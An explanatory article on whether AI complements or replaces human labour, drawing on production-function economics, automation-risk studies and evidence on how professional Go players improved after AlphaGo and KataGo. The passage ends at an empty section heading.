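# Will AI replace human workers or complement them? The debate since AlphaGo

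## What does it mean for AI to complement or replace human work?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to paid work. One view is that AI will replace people by doing what they now do, so employers will need fewer workers. The other is that AI will complement people by making each hour of their work worth more. People had much the same argument about power looms and computers. The argument gained a new reference point in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest living players of the board game Go.

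Part of the disagreement is about what "replace" means. A task is a single unit of work, such as reading a scan or translating a page, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Someone who predicts that "AI will replace humans" may mean that AI will take over a task, remove a job, put a particular worker out of work, or lower the demand for human labour as a whole. Each of these can be true while the next is false, as the recent history of translation shows.

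### Four meanings of "replace"

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, runs its own machine translation service, eTranslation. The Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) reports that eTranslation produced more than 890 million pages in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017, when the service began. The Commission's translation department produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025. Much of the machine's output is probably text that nobody would have paid a person to translate, but even so, the machine has taken over much of the task of translation.

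Machine translation has not eliminated the translator's job. The department still had 1,895 staff in 2025, 68% of them language experts. For some language pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *How the EU translates*, the machine does most of the translation and a qualified translator corrects the draft before publication, a step known as post-editing. Translators working on these language pairs now do more checking and less drafting.

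CEPA's *Will AI Topple the European Tower of Babel?* reports that the European Commission's permanent translators fell from 2,450 to around 2,000, while the material to translate grew from two million pages in 2013 to 2.5 million in 2022. That is about 50% more pages per permanent translator, although software doesn't account for the whole difference, because the Commission also sends work to outside contractors. Jobs can also disappear without anyone being put out of work, as when an employer leaves the posts of retiring staff empty. And a freelance translator can lose most of their clients without anyone abolishing a post.

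Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment was lower where people had taken up Google Translate more. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of all American jobs is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages have slipped. This is good evidence that cheap machine translation hurts translators, but not that it lowers the demand for labour in general, because people who leave translation may find other work, and a firm that can now afford to sell in Finnish may hire salespeople. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues that earlier technologies often destroyed specific jobs without permanently reducing the total demand for labour, but considers it an open question whether AI will follow this pattern.

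A fall in total demand need not show up as unemployment either, because the same number of people may stay in work for less money. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks unemployment, movement between occupations, wages and the labour share (the part of total income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) separately in its model of the years to 2030.

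These claims are easy to confuse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years. He had turned a forecast about a task, reading medical images, into advice about a career. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all American occupations. These figures show that an occupation can prosper for a decade after a well-informed person predicts that AI will take over its central task. They do not show that AI made radiologists more valuable; the specialists who spoke to CNN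 pointed to an ageing population and demand for imaging.

### Automation, augmentation and exposure

Economists call it automation when "new equipment, robots, software, or algorithms take over tasks" that people used to perform (*Tasks at Work*, 2026). Augmentation means that a machine helps a person with a task the person still does, as when an algorithm helps a physician make a diagnosis.

"Automation" and "augmentation" describe who does a task, while "substitute" and "complement" describe how a machine changes the value of human work. A machine is a substitute for labour if it can do the same work, so that buyers use less labour when the machine gets cheaper. It is a complement if it makes an extra hour of human work more valuable. Knowing whether a task is automated or augmented is often not enough to tell whether the machine is a substitute or a complement. Automating one task can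 raise the value of another. For example, a translator who no longer has to type first drafts may be worth more to an employer as a checker. Augmentation can also put people out of work. If software lets every translator handle twice as many pages, and clients want no more pages than before, half the translators are enough.

The same tool can also help some workers while taking work from others. The European Commission lets its translators choose whether to use machine output, and other staff use the same service to get raw translations for themselves. The tool helps both translators who start from its draft and officials who want the gist of a letter in Hungarian. But some of those officials would once have sent the letter to a translator, so translators no longer get that work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) quotes the economist Ajay Agrawal and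 colleagues, who write that one worker's automation "is another's augmentation". Their example is satellite navigation, which allowed people who did not know a city's streets to drive for Uber. Newcomers could earn a living this way, but the knowledge that other drivers had spent years acquiring was no longer scarce.

Whether AI complements or replaces a worker depends partly on which tasks it takes over. Steele and Cruz report David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that automating the expert tasks in an occupation opens it to more people and lowers its wages, while automating the inexpert tasks does the opposite. Such shifts don't show up in averages. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), growing spending on AI moves income from "substitutable" workers to "complementary" ones, and one group gains exactly the share of income that the other loses. If AI spending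 came to 10% of output and half of it went to complementary workers, 5% of all income would move from substitutable to complementary workers, while the labour share of the economy would stay the same.

Much of the research on AI and jobs measures exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not show whether workers gain or lose. For example, one recent measure is based on records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. If people regularly use Claude for a task it can feasibly do, the task scores 0.5 when they use Claude only as an aid and 1 when they hand the task over entirely. An occupation can therefore get a fairly high score even if none of its tasks are automated. Steele and Cruz also compared seven exposure measures and found marked differences in which jobs they identified as exposed.

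Even an accurate measure of exposure would not be enough to forecast job losses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A firm may have access to an AI that can do a task and still give the task to a person, because the AI's mistakes would be expensive or because the task is hard to separate from supervision and coordination.

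### People and machines in one equation

Economists usually study substitution with a production function, an equation that relates what an economy (or a firm) produces to what it uses. The standard one for this purpose is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is output.
- K is the quantity of machines, here including AI.
- L is the quantity of human labour.
- a is a number between 0 and 1, the weight of machines in production; labour has the remaining weight, 1−a.
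- ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1 that fixes how easily machines and people can stand in for each other.

Because ρ is hard to interpret, economists convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, producers raise the ratio of machines to labour by about σ%. The two are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) applies these terms to AI and labour. Steele and Cruz give live translation software that replaces a human translator at a public event as an example of σ above 1. Their example of σ below 1 is an anaesthetist and the equipment that monitors the patient, since neither is much use without the other. At the extremes, σ = 0 means that people and machines work only in fixed proportions, and an infinite σ (ρ = 1) means that machines can always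 replace people at a constant rate.

To get from output to pay, assume that employers compete for workers. The wage then equals the extra output that one more unit of labour brings, which for this function is

wage = (1−a) × Y^(1−ρ) × L^(ρ−1)

as Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show in a slightly more general form. The labour share is the wage times L, divided by Y.

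Now take a = 0.5 and L = 1, and let the number of machines K grow from 1 to 4. At the start, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and labour gets 50% of income, whatever the value of σ. What happens next depends on σ. When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output becomes 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6. The wage is 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28, and labour's share is 1.28/1.6, or 80%. The same steps give the other rows. (At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and economists use its limiting form, which here is the square root of K times L.)

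| Case | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K = 1 (any σ) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| K = 4, σ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 80% |
| K = 4, σ = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| K = 4, σ = 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| K = 4, perfect substitutes | 2.50 | 0.50 | 20% |

With σ = 0.5, the supply of labour limits production. Output in this example could never exceed 2, however many machines were added, so the machines' owners bid up the wage. With σ = 2, machines can raise output largely on their own, and their owners take most of the gain. The wage still rises by half, because output grows to 2.25 times its old level while labour's share of it falls by a third. If K rose to 100, the wage would reach 2.75 and labour's share would fall to 9%.

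So a "substitute" in this technical sense need not lower wages. At σ = 2, machines are gross substitutes for labour, but they also complement it in the ordinary sense that they make an hour of human work worth more. The wage rises in every row except the last, where substitution is perfect and the wage stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, prove that more or better machines never reduce the wage under any production function with two inputs and constant returns to scale (double both inputs and output doubles). σ determines what happens to labour's share of income, which falls when σ is above 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* describes σ as the parameter that governs whether automation displaces workers or complements them, which is correct for labour's share of income but not, in this two-input setting, for wages.

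### What it takes for wages to fall

Acemoglu and Restrepo regard their own proof as a reason to distrust the model. They point to evidence that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the places that adopted them, which could not happen if automation only meant more or better machines. They argue that automation lets machines do tasks that only people could do before, and that the model leaves this out. In the equation above, this corresponds roughly to a rise in a, the weight of machines, and a matching fall in 1−a.

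A rise in a can increase output and still lower the wage. With σ = 2 and K = 4, raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 increases output from 2.25 to 2.89, but the wage falls from 0.75 to 0.51 and labour's share from 33% to 18%. With σ = 0.5, the same change raises the wage slightly, from 1.28 to 1.33, although labour's share still falls, from 80% to 63%. This fits the general result of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-by-task model, in which automating more tasks always cuts the labour share, and also cuts the wage unless the gain in productivity is large enough.

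Wages can also fall because something other than labour is scarce. Suppose production needs people, machines and a fixed amount of land. As machines multiply, they crowd the land, leaving less for each person and each machine to work with. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, thinks this crowding is the missing step in the common intuition that nobody will pay a person a decent wage once a robot can do the same work for pennies. The robot's low running cost alone does not lower wages across the economy. Crowding does, but only if robots are very close substitutes for people.

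How closely machines must substitute for workers before wages fall depends on the scarce input's share of income. In Trammell and Korinek's version, where land takes a constant share, a growing stock of machines lowers wages only if ρ is greater than the share that goes to everything except land. They put the present share of natural resources below 5%. At 5%, ρ would have to exceed 0.95, which means a σ above 20. Even with perfect substitutes, going from one machine to four would then lower the wage by less than 5%. If the scarce input took a third of income, the threshold would fall to σ = 3. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds a threshold of about 3 in a model where ordinary physical capital is the third input, and considers it well above standard estimates.

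Most of those estimates of σ lie between 0.5 and 1, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, who also cite a well-known one above 1. But they are based on the kinds of capital that firms have used until now, such as lathes and lorries, so they are weak evidence about software that drafts contracts. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cautions that they do not pertain specifically to AI. σ also need not stay constant, and Trammell expects it to rise, perhaps unevenly, as machines learn to do more of what people do.

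## What did people conclude about work when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, a result few specialists had expected. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015, but two experts in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* still predicted that Lee would win. Conn (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* that a few months earlier most AI researchers would have put such a victory about a decade away.

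One reason was the number of possible moves. At a typical point a chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, according to Founding Fuel's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Se-dol* (2016). Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go positions are also hard to judge, and strong players rely on intuition and loose maxims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Conn that researchers had expected a successful program to break the board into parts and analyse each one, as people do, but that nobody had worked out how to program this.

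AlphaGo used one algorithm, trained on records of past games, to pick out promising moves and another to estimate each move's chance of leading to a win. It also improved by playing against versions of itself. Russell saw little new in the design and concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought".

Two moves became famous. DeepMind estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which was just as improbable. Google presented both moves as signs that Lee and AlphaGo had pushed each other towards new ideas.

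### What can a board game show about jobs?

AlphaGo's win was good evidence that machines could learn, from examples and practice, skills that experts can't fully explain, such as recognising a strong Go position. Yu and Cianciolo (2016), in *What AlphaGo’s Win Means for Your Job*, concluded that expert pattern recognition would soon be cheap. They thought an art expert's sense that a painting is a forgery and a doctor's ability to diagnose patients almost as they walk in would be among the first human advantages to disappear. They expected new jobs to appear in work that needs empathy and long-range planning.

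Expert pattern recognition is unusually easy for a machine to learn in Go. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a definite result, so AlphaGo could play huge numbers of games against itself and learn from who won. A program could not learn medicine this way, because no hospital could let it treat patients at random. As Founding Fuel pointed out, AlphaGo also faced no vague goals, unclear rules or group dynamics. A human operator sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. Google wrote that it was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly perform the full range of human intellectual tasks.

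In 2016 these were good reasons to doubt that AlphaGo's methods would soon take over office work, but weaker reasons to think that office work would be safe for long, since experts had also thought Go was safe for another decade. The machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn that general AI might need fewer further breakthroughs than people had believed.

The match showed little about the demand for human work. Professional Go can survive a machine that outplays every professional, because spectators and sponsors pay for contests between people. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, made this point at a World Economic Forum meeting in June 2016, noting that people still play chess and hold spelling bees although computers are better at both. This is little comfort to most workers. A firm that pays for bookkeeping, for example, wants accurate accounts and loses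 nothing if a machine keeps them.

### The case for partnership

George was speaking on a panel in Tianjin, China, which concluded that people and AI "can and should coexist". The World Economic Forum's *Humans and Artificial Intelligence Should Coexist* (2016) urged readers to stop framing the debate as "human vs machine". Coexistence is a weaker claim than complementarity, and Lee Sedol, who was also on the panel, did not expect coexistence to last in every occupation. He thought human drivers and self-driving cars could share the roads at first, but that in 20 or 30 years "we will not need drivers anymore".

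Fan Hui's experience was better evidence for partnership. Fan said playing AlphaGo had made him a better player and taught him to see things he had missed before. By March 2016 his world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300, according to a Wired report cited in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. But this is one player over a few months, with no similar player for comparison. Rankings are also relative, and almost none of Fan's rivals had access to AlphaGo at the time. If they had all played it too, they might all have improved without Fan rising in the rankings.

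In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and afterwards played alongside professionals in cooperative games. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reports that Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschool children in the town, had feared for the future of the game after Lee's defeat, but that the summit led Qian to think about "how to use AI to help us".

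The pair games were a demonstration in which each side had both a professional and a copy of AlphaGo, so the result could not show whether the professional made AlphaGo stronger or weaker. That question had already come up with teams of chess players and computers. Qian's change of mind came before anyone could know what strong Go software would do to the demand for Go lessons.

### The case for displacement

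Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an essay from the week of the match, concluded that "machines will likely replace us in any well-defined task". It argued that a hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe because its maker did not have to make it good at anything else. People are good at many things, so a special-purpose machine will eventually beat them at any precisely stated task. The essay offered the consolation that people keep redefining what they are trying to do, but it did not explain why anyone would pay them for it. That consolation has also weakened since 2016, because language models are not special-purpose machines, and the same model can draft a contract and debug a program.

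The online magazine Plus (2016) used Lee's defeat to introduce an argument that the computer scientist Moshe Vardi had made in a talk in December 2015, before the match. Vardi pointed out that productivity, output, employment and household income in the United States rose together from 1953 until the early 1980s. After that, productivity and output kept growing while private employment and median household income flattened. Manufacturers produced more with fewer workers. Vardi did not think new industries would make up for this, because only 0.5% of the American labour force in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000. Vardi gave the example of horses, whose employment peaked in 1915 and for whom no new jobs appeared.

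These figures are good evidence against the idea that growth automatically reaches most workers, but weak evidence about AI. The trend broke decades before the methods behind AlphaGo worked well, and the series ends in 2011, shortly after a recession that destroyed an unusually large number of jobs. The 0.5% figure also leaves out new kinds of work in old industries, such as data analysis in hospitals.

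Many members of the public shared Vardi's worry. In a survey for the British Science Association, 60% of people thought robots and AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Conn discussed the survey together with AlphaGo's victory, but it can't have been a reaction to the final result, because Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported it on 11 March, before the match ended. The association's chair, David Willetts, replied that the greater problem was that AI could not fill vacant jobs quickly enough. Opinion seems to have changed little since. In a later King's College London poll, described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, six in ten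 people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, though the question was different.

### How much work resembles Go?

If machines win at well-defined tasks, the number of jobs at risk depends on how much work is well defined. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford had estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two". A speaker at the Tianjin meeting quoted the figure, and by August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations.

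Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model that related these labels to nine characteristics of each occupation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They chose these characteristics to capture what they saw as the main obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation that scored above 0.7 as at high risk.

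When the researchers fitted the model to half of the labels, it predicted the other half well. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that there is no "gold standard" of occupations actually at risk to check them against. Some of the labels look doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the researchers classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although people in these jobs also interview staff and give advice. The share of workers at high risk also depends on the threshold chosen. Coelli and Borland's recalculation puts it at 64% with a threshold of 0.5, but only 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

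Frey and Osborne's 47% figure is at most an estimate of the share of jobs that automation could displace, because they left out wages, regulation and any jobs that automation might create. They did not forecast that those jobs would disappear, and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the figure at 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% worked without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92%, yet only 4% worked without either.

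Arntz and colleagues reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities rather than judging afresh what machines could do. They matched the probabilities to a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, and estimated how they varied with those tasks and with other characteristics, such as education. They used the result to calculate a new probability for each worker and kept the cut-off at 70%. Most of the very high and very low probabilities moved towards the middle, which left far fewer workers above the cut-off.

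They attributed the drop from 47% to 9% to differences between workers in the same occupation. Coelli and Borland think the main cause is the survey, which sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and asks about a limited set of tasks. Suppose half the workers in one group belong to an occupation with a score of 0.95, and the other half to one with a score of 0.25. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, the model gives everyone about 0.6, and the share at high risk falls from half the group to zero. If Coelli and Borland are right, much of the drop comes from coarse data.

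Frey and Osborne have a different objection to estimates that count tasks. Lamplighters lost their jobs because electric lighting made climbing lampposts unnecessary, they write in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, even though nobody had built a robot that could do the climbing. The same could happen to the shop assistants whom Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate, because an online shop does not need a machine that can chat with customers across a counter.

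### How have the estimates fared?

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033, so a final verdict is not yet possible, but early results did not suggest the start of a collapse. Coelli and Borland found that American employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11% in the others. The number of personal care aides, a supposedly high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to more than two million. Occupations with higher probabilities of automation tended to grow more slowly, but most of this link disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for which jobs consisted of routine work. Frey and Osborne's probabilities therefore added little to a distinction economists had already been using for years.

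International data show a similar pattern. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that from 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not see lower employment growth overall. The OECD explains elsewhere that the paper's risk scores came from a later estimate, which put 14% of jobs across the countries studied and 10% of American jobs at high risk.

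In 2022, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the occupations that writers on automation often used as examples. It found little sign that job losses in these occupations had sped up since the years before the AI boom. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) found more support for the exposure measures. Individual measures failed to predict unemployment in American occupations between 2010 and 2020, but a combination of them had substantial predictive power, perhaps because each captured a different part of what AI could do.

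All of these tests use employment data from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they can't show what language models have done to jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total American employment will grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, but fall by 3.9% in office and administrative support, 2.0% in sales and 1.1% in production. Frey and Osborne had considered most office support and production work, and a good deal of sales work, to be at high risk. They seem to have been right about the direction, but a fall of 3.9% would leave almost all office jobs in place in 2034. Frey and Osborne have argued that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, which may be a serious problem when AI is changing so fast.

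Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates may have understated the risk of automation for some well-paid work. They had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low risk because they expected machines to struggle with creativity and social intelligence. Ten years later, when models could write essays and code, they asked whether they had underestimated how much work could soon be automated, and concluded, with qualifications, that they had not. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey still expected the obstacles identified in 2013 to limit automation unless there were major breakthroughs. The two also suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit, but the models have since improved beyond what they expected.

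They reasoned partly from AlphaGo, which could improve because winning at Go is easy to define, whereas nobody can define a score for an original work of art. Language models have since made this distinction a less reliable guide to which jobs are safe. Their developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers, so a model can learn to write a persuasive essay without rules that define a winning one.

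## Did Go players gain or lose from superhuman AI?

Professional Go players have played measurably better since they began studying with superhuman AI, meaning AI that beats the best people at an activity. It is less clear that they are better off. They still compete in tournaments, but AI has taken over some of the work they used to do between games, and there is little data on their incomes.

### How did their play change?

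In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.86 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. As the judge they used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the best move it could find and after the move the professional had played. The difference gave a score for the quality of the decision:

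quality = 100 − (chance of winning with KataGo's move − chance of winning with the player's move)

Shin and colleagues scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's move, taking one point off 100 for each percentage point lost. A professional who found KataGo's move scored 100, and one whose move left a 47% chance of winning, where KataGo's would have left 50%, scored 97. The researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier research suggested that people learn most from AI in that stage.

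They then compared years while holding the players constant, so that changes in who was playing could not explain the result. To their surprise, quality barely rose between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's win in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from any in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 therefore scored 50. As more games were recorded over the decades, players had to go further into a game to reach a new sequence, so this novelty score drifted down until superhuman AI arrived, after which it jumped.

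To connect the two measures, the researchers estimated how the quality of a move depended on when the professional played it and whether it was the novel move of its game. They allowed for differences between players and between earlier and later moves. With other moves before AI set at zero, their estimates work out as follows, in percentage points of winning chance:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
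| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, novel moves were on average 0.608 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, both kinds were better, and the gap had shrunk to 0.093 points.

The paper's title still gives novelty more credit than these numbers support. By this definition, each game has only one novel move, out of as many as 60 counted. Novel moves improved more than the rest, but they are so few that they account for only about 3% of the total gain in quality. Under a broader definition, novelty might account for more of the gain, since the positions after the novel move are also new. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

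### Did players learn or just memorise?

A professional who memorised KataGo's openings could score well without understanding them. Shin and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Players also improved in their replies just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

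Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorised the right answers, because 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. To test whether the new moves were AI's inventions, the researchers generated 600,000 moves by having AI play itself. They added these to the database as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's win, so that a professional who copied one of the sequences would no longer be counted as playing something new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

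The result for moves 21 to 50 is the most convincing of these. The test that removed KataGo's first choices is weaker because a position often has several good moves, so a player who had memorised KataGo's second choice, or another program's first choice, would still count as departing from KataGo. Together, though, the tests make it unlikely that memory is the whole explanation. Professionals seem to have learned some general principles from AI and applied them in positions they had never seen.

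A harder problem is that all professionals got access to superhuman programs at about the same time, so Shin and colleagues could compare players before and after but had no comparison group without AI. Another change around 2016 might therefore explain part of the rise, although it would have to be one that had not happened in the previous 66 years.

### Which players improved most?

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, came closer to having a comparison group. They compared professionals' moves before and after February 2017, when an update to the program Leela first gave the public an AI that could beat the best professionals. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, but players could not download it. The study scored 749,190 moves, the first 30 of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, a professional's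 chance of winning after an average move was 2.47 percentage points lower than it would have been after the best available move. After the update, this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Since professionals may not use a computer during a match, the gains must have come from their own skill.

Choi and colleagues then compared players likely to have used AI more with those likely to have used it less. Players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older ones, though the two groups had followed similar trends before 2017. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, whose country had shown less interest in AlphaGo. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had no visible effect, so having a computer to practise against was not enough to improve play.

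The researchers acknowledge that they "do not have a clean control group", because older and Japanese players used AI too, so their comparisons probably understate AI's effect. The comparisons and the sudden change after decades of flat results are together good evidence that AI caused most of the improvement.

The gains were largest in the opening. Younger players gained about 0.20 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 more over the first 180, which implies a difference of roughly 0.02 points per move after move 30. Choi and colleagues think this is because nobody can calculate far enough to know which move is best when there are few stones on the board. Professionals had therefore relied on convention, and some of the conventions were wrong. Later in the game, they can work out more for themselves.

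Professionals at every level improved. The gap between their moves and the best move shrank by up to 49.3% in the bottom fifth of the ranking and by up to 44.8% in the top tenth, so weaker professionals caught up slightly. Lee Sedol argued instead that AI had widened the gap between stronger and weaker players because the top players make better use of it, in a July 2026 lecture reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, Lee told an audience in Seoul that September that a player who understood even three out of ten AI moves could rank among the best. He compared the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who now leads the world ranking, to that between heaven and earth.

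Lee has not competed since 2019, so the gap between him and Shin Jin-seo is weak evidence about players who are still active. But he may be right about the top players. Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019, and their figures for stronger and weaker professionals come from the opening, which is the easiest part of the game to prepare at home. Weaker professionals could have caught up in the opening while the best players learned more about the rest of the game.

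### More new moves, but less variety

The same team reported a downside in *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which examines joseki, the standard corner exchanges that players have refined over centuries. A good joseki leaves both sides with an equal chance. The researchers defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and traced 80,952 patterns through professional games from 2003 to 2021.

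For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played. After Leela's release, their share rose to as much as 37%. By a standard index of concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen patterns were the same rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before 2017 soon made up 18.7% of the total.

This is consistent with the finding that novelty increased, because the two papers measure different things. Shin and colleagues checked whether a sequence had appeared in earlier games, while *The dual edges of AI* measured how many different patterns players were using at one time. If professionals all abandon old openings for the same few new ones, variety falls even though the openings are new.

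The best players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, the top tenth of professionals chose one of ten patterns 66.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The program does not explain why its moves are good, but Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players can work this out, along with how to follow the moves up. That fits Lee's view that AI benefits those who already understand the most.

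Players may since have moved away from imitating AI. Lee said in September 2026 that, after years of study, professionals understood AI well enough that they had begun playing a human kind of Go again. In an interview with Lantz in August 2026, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said he thought top players mostly no longer applied what they learned from playing AI to their matches against each other, and now studied the principles behind openings more than exact sequences. The figures on concentration stop in 2021, so they can't confirm this.

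### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

By 2026 almost all professionals routinely used AI to prepare openings before a match and to review the game afterwards, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). Lee said that players used to spend the day before a match resting or looking over game records, but now practise with AI until just before it starts.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, tested how far this had brought him by playing three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. But he started each game with a two-stone handicap, an advantage that Morse put at about 18 points. The claim in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is therefore true only of a series played with a handicap.

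The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that he had five hours a game, plus 30 seconds a move once those ran out, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse believed the organisers had also turned down features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. The result was still impressive, because FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones, and Morse could not recall anyone beating it by as much as 11.5 points.

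In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin Jin-seo said he had become convinced that people could narrow the gap with AI, but he did not think he had beaten it. He had asked for the two-stone handicap himself, because a person playing at full strength could still hardly hold out in an even game.

His first win, in the second game, shows how AI can improve a human player. Early in the game he steered play into a long, complicated joseki that filled a whole corner, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. According to Morse, he could play it without error because he had learned the correct responses from KataGo beforehand. But the match showed that ten years of learning from superhuman AI had not made the best human player its equal. Sponsors still wanted Shin Jin-seo to play, so they must have valued something besides the strongest possible Go.

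He still received 250 million won (roughly $170,000), including his match fee, and a luxury car, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Morse had heard that the sponsors were wealthy Korean fans who hoped to repeat the match every year with the world's top player. In this case, a professional got paid work because people wanted to see how a human would do against a superhuman program.

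### What did Lee Sedol lose?

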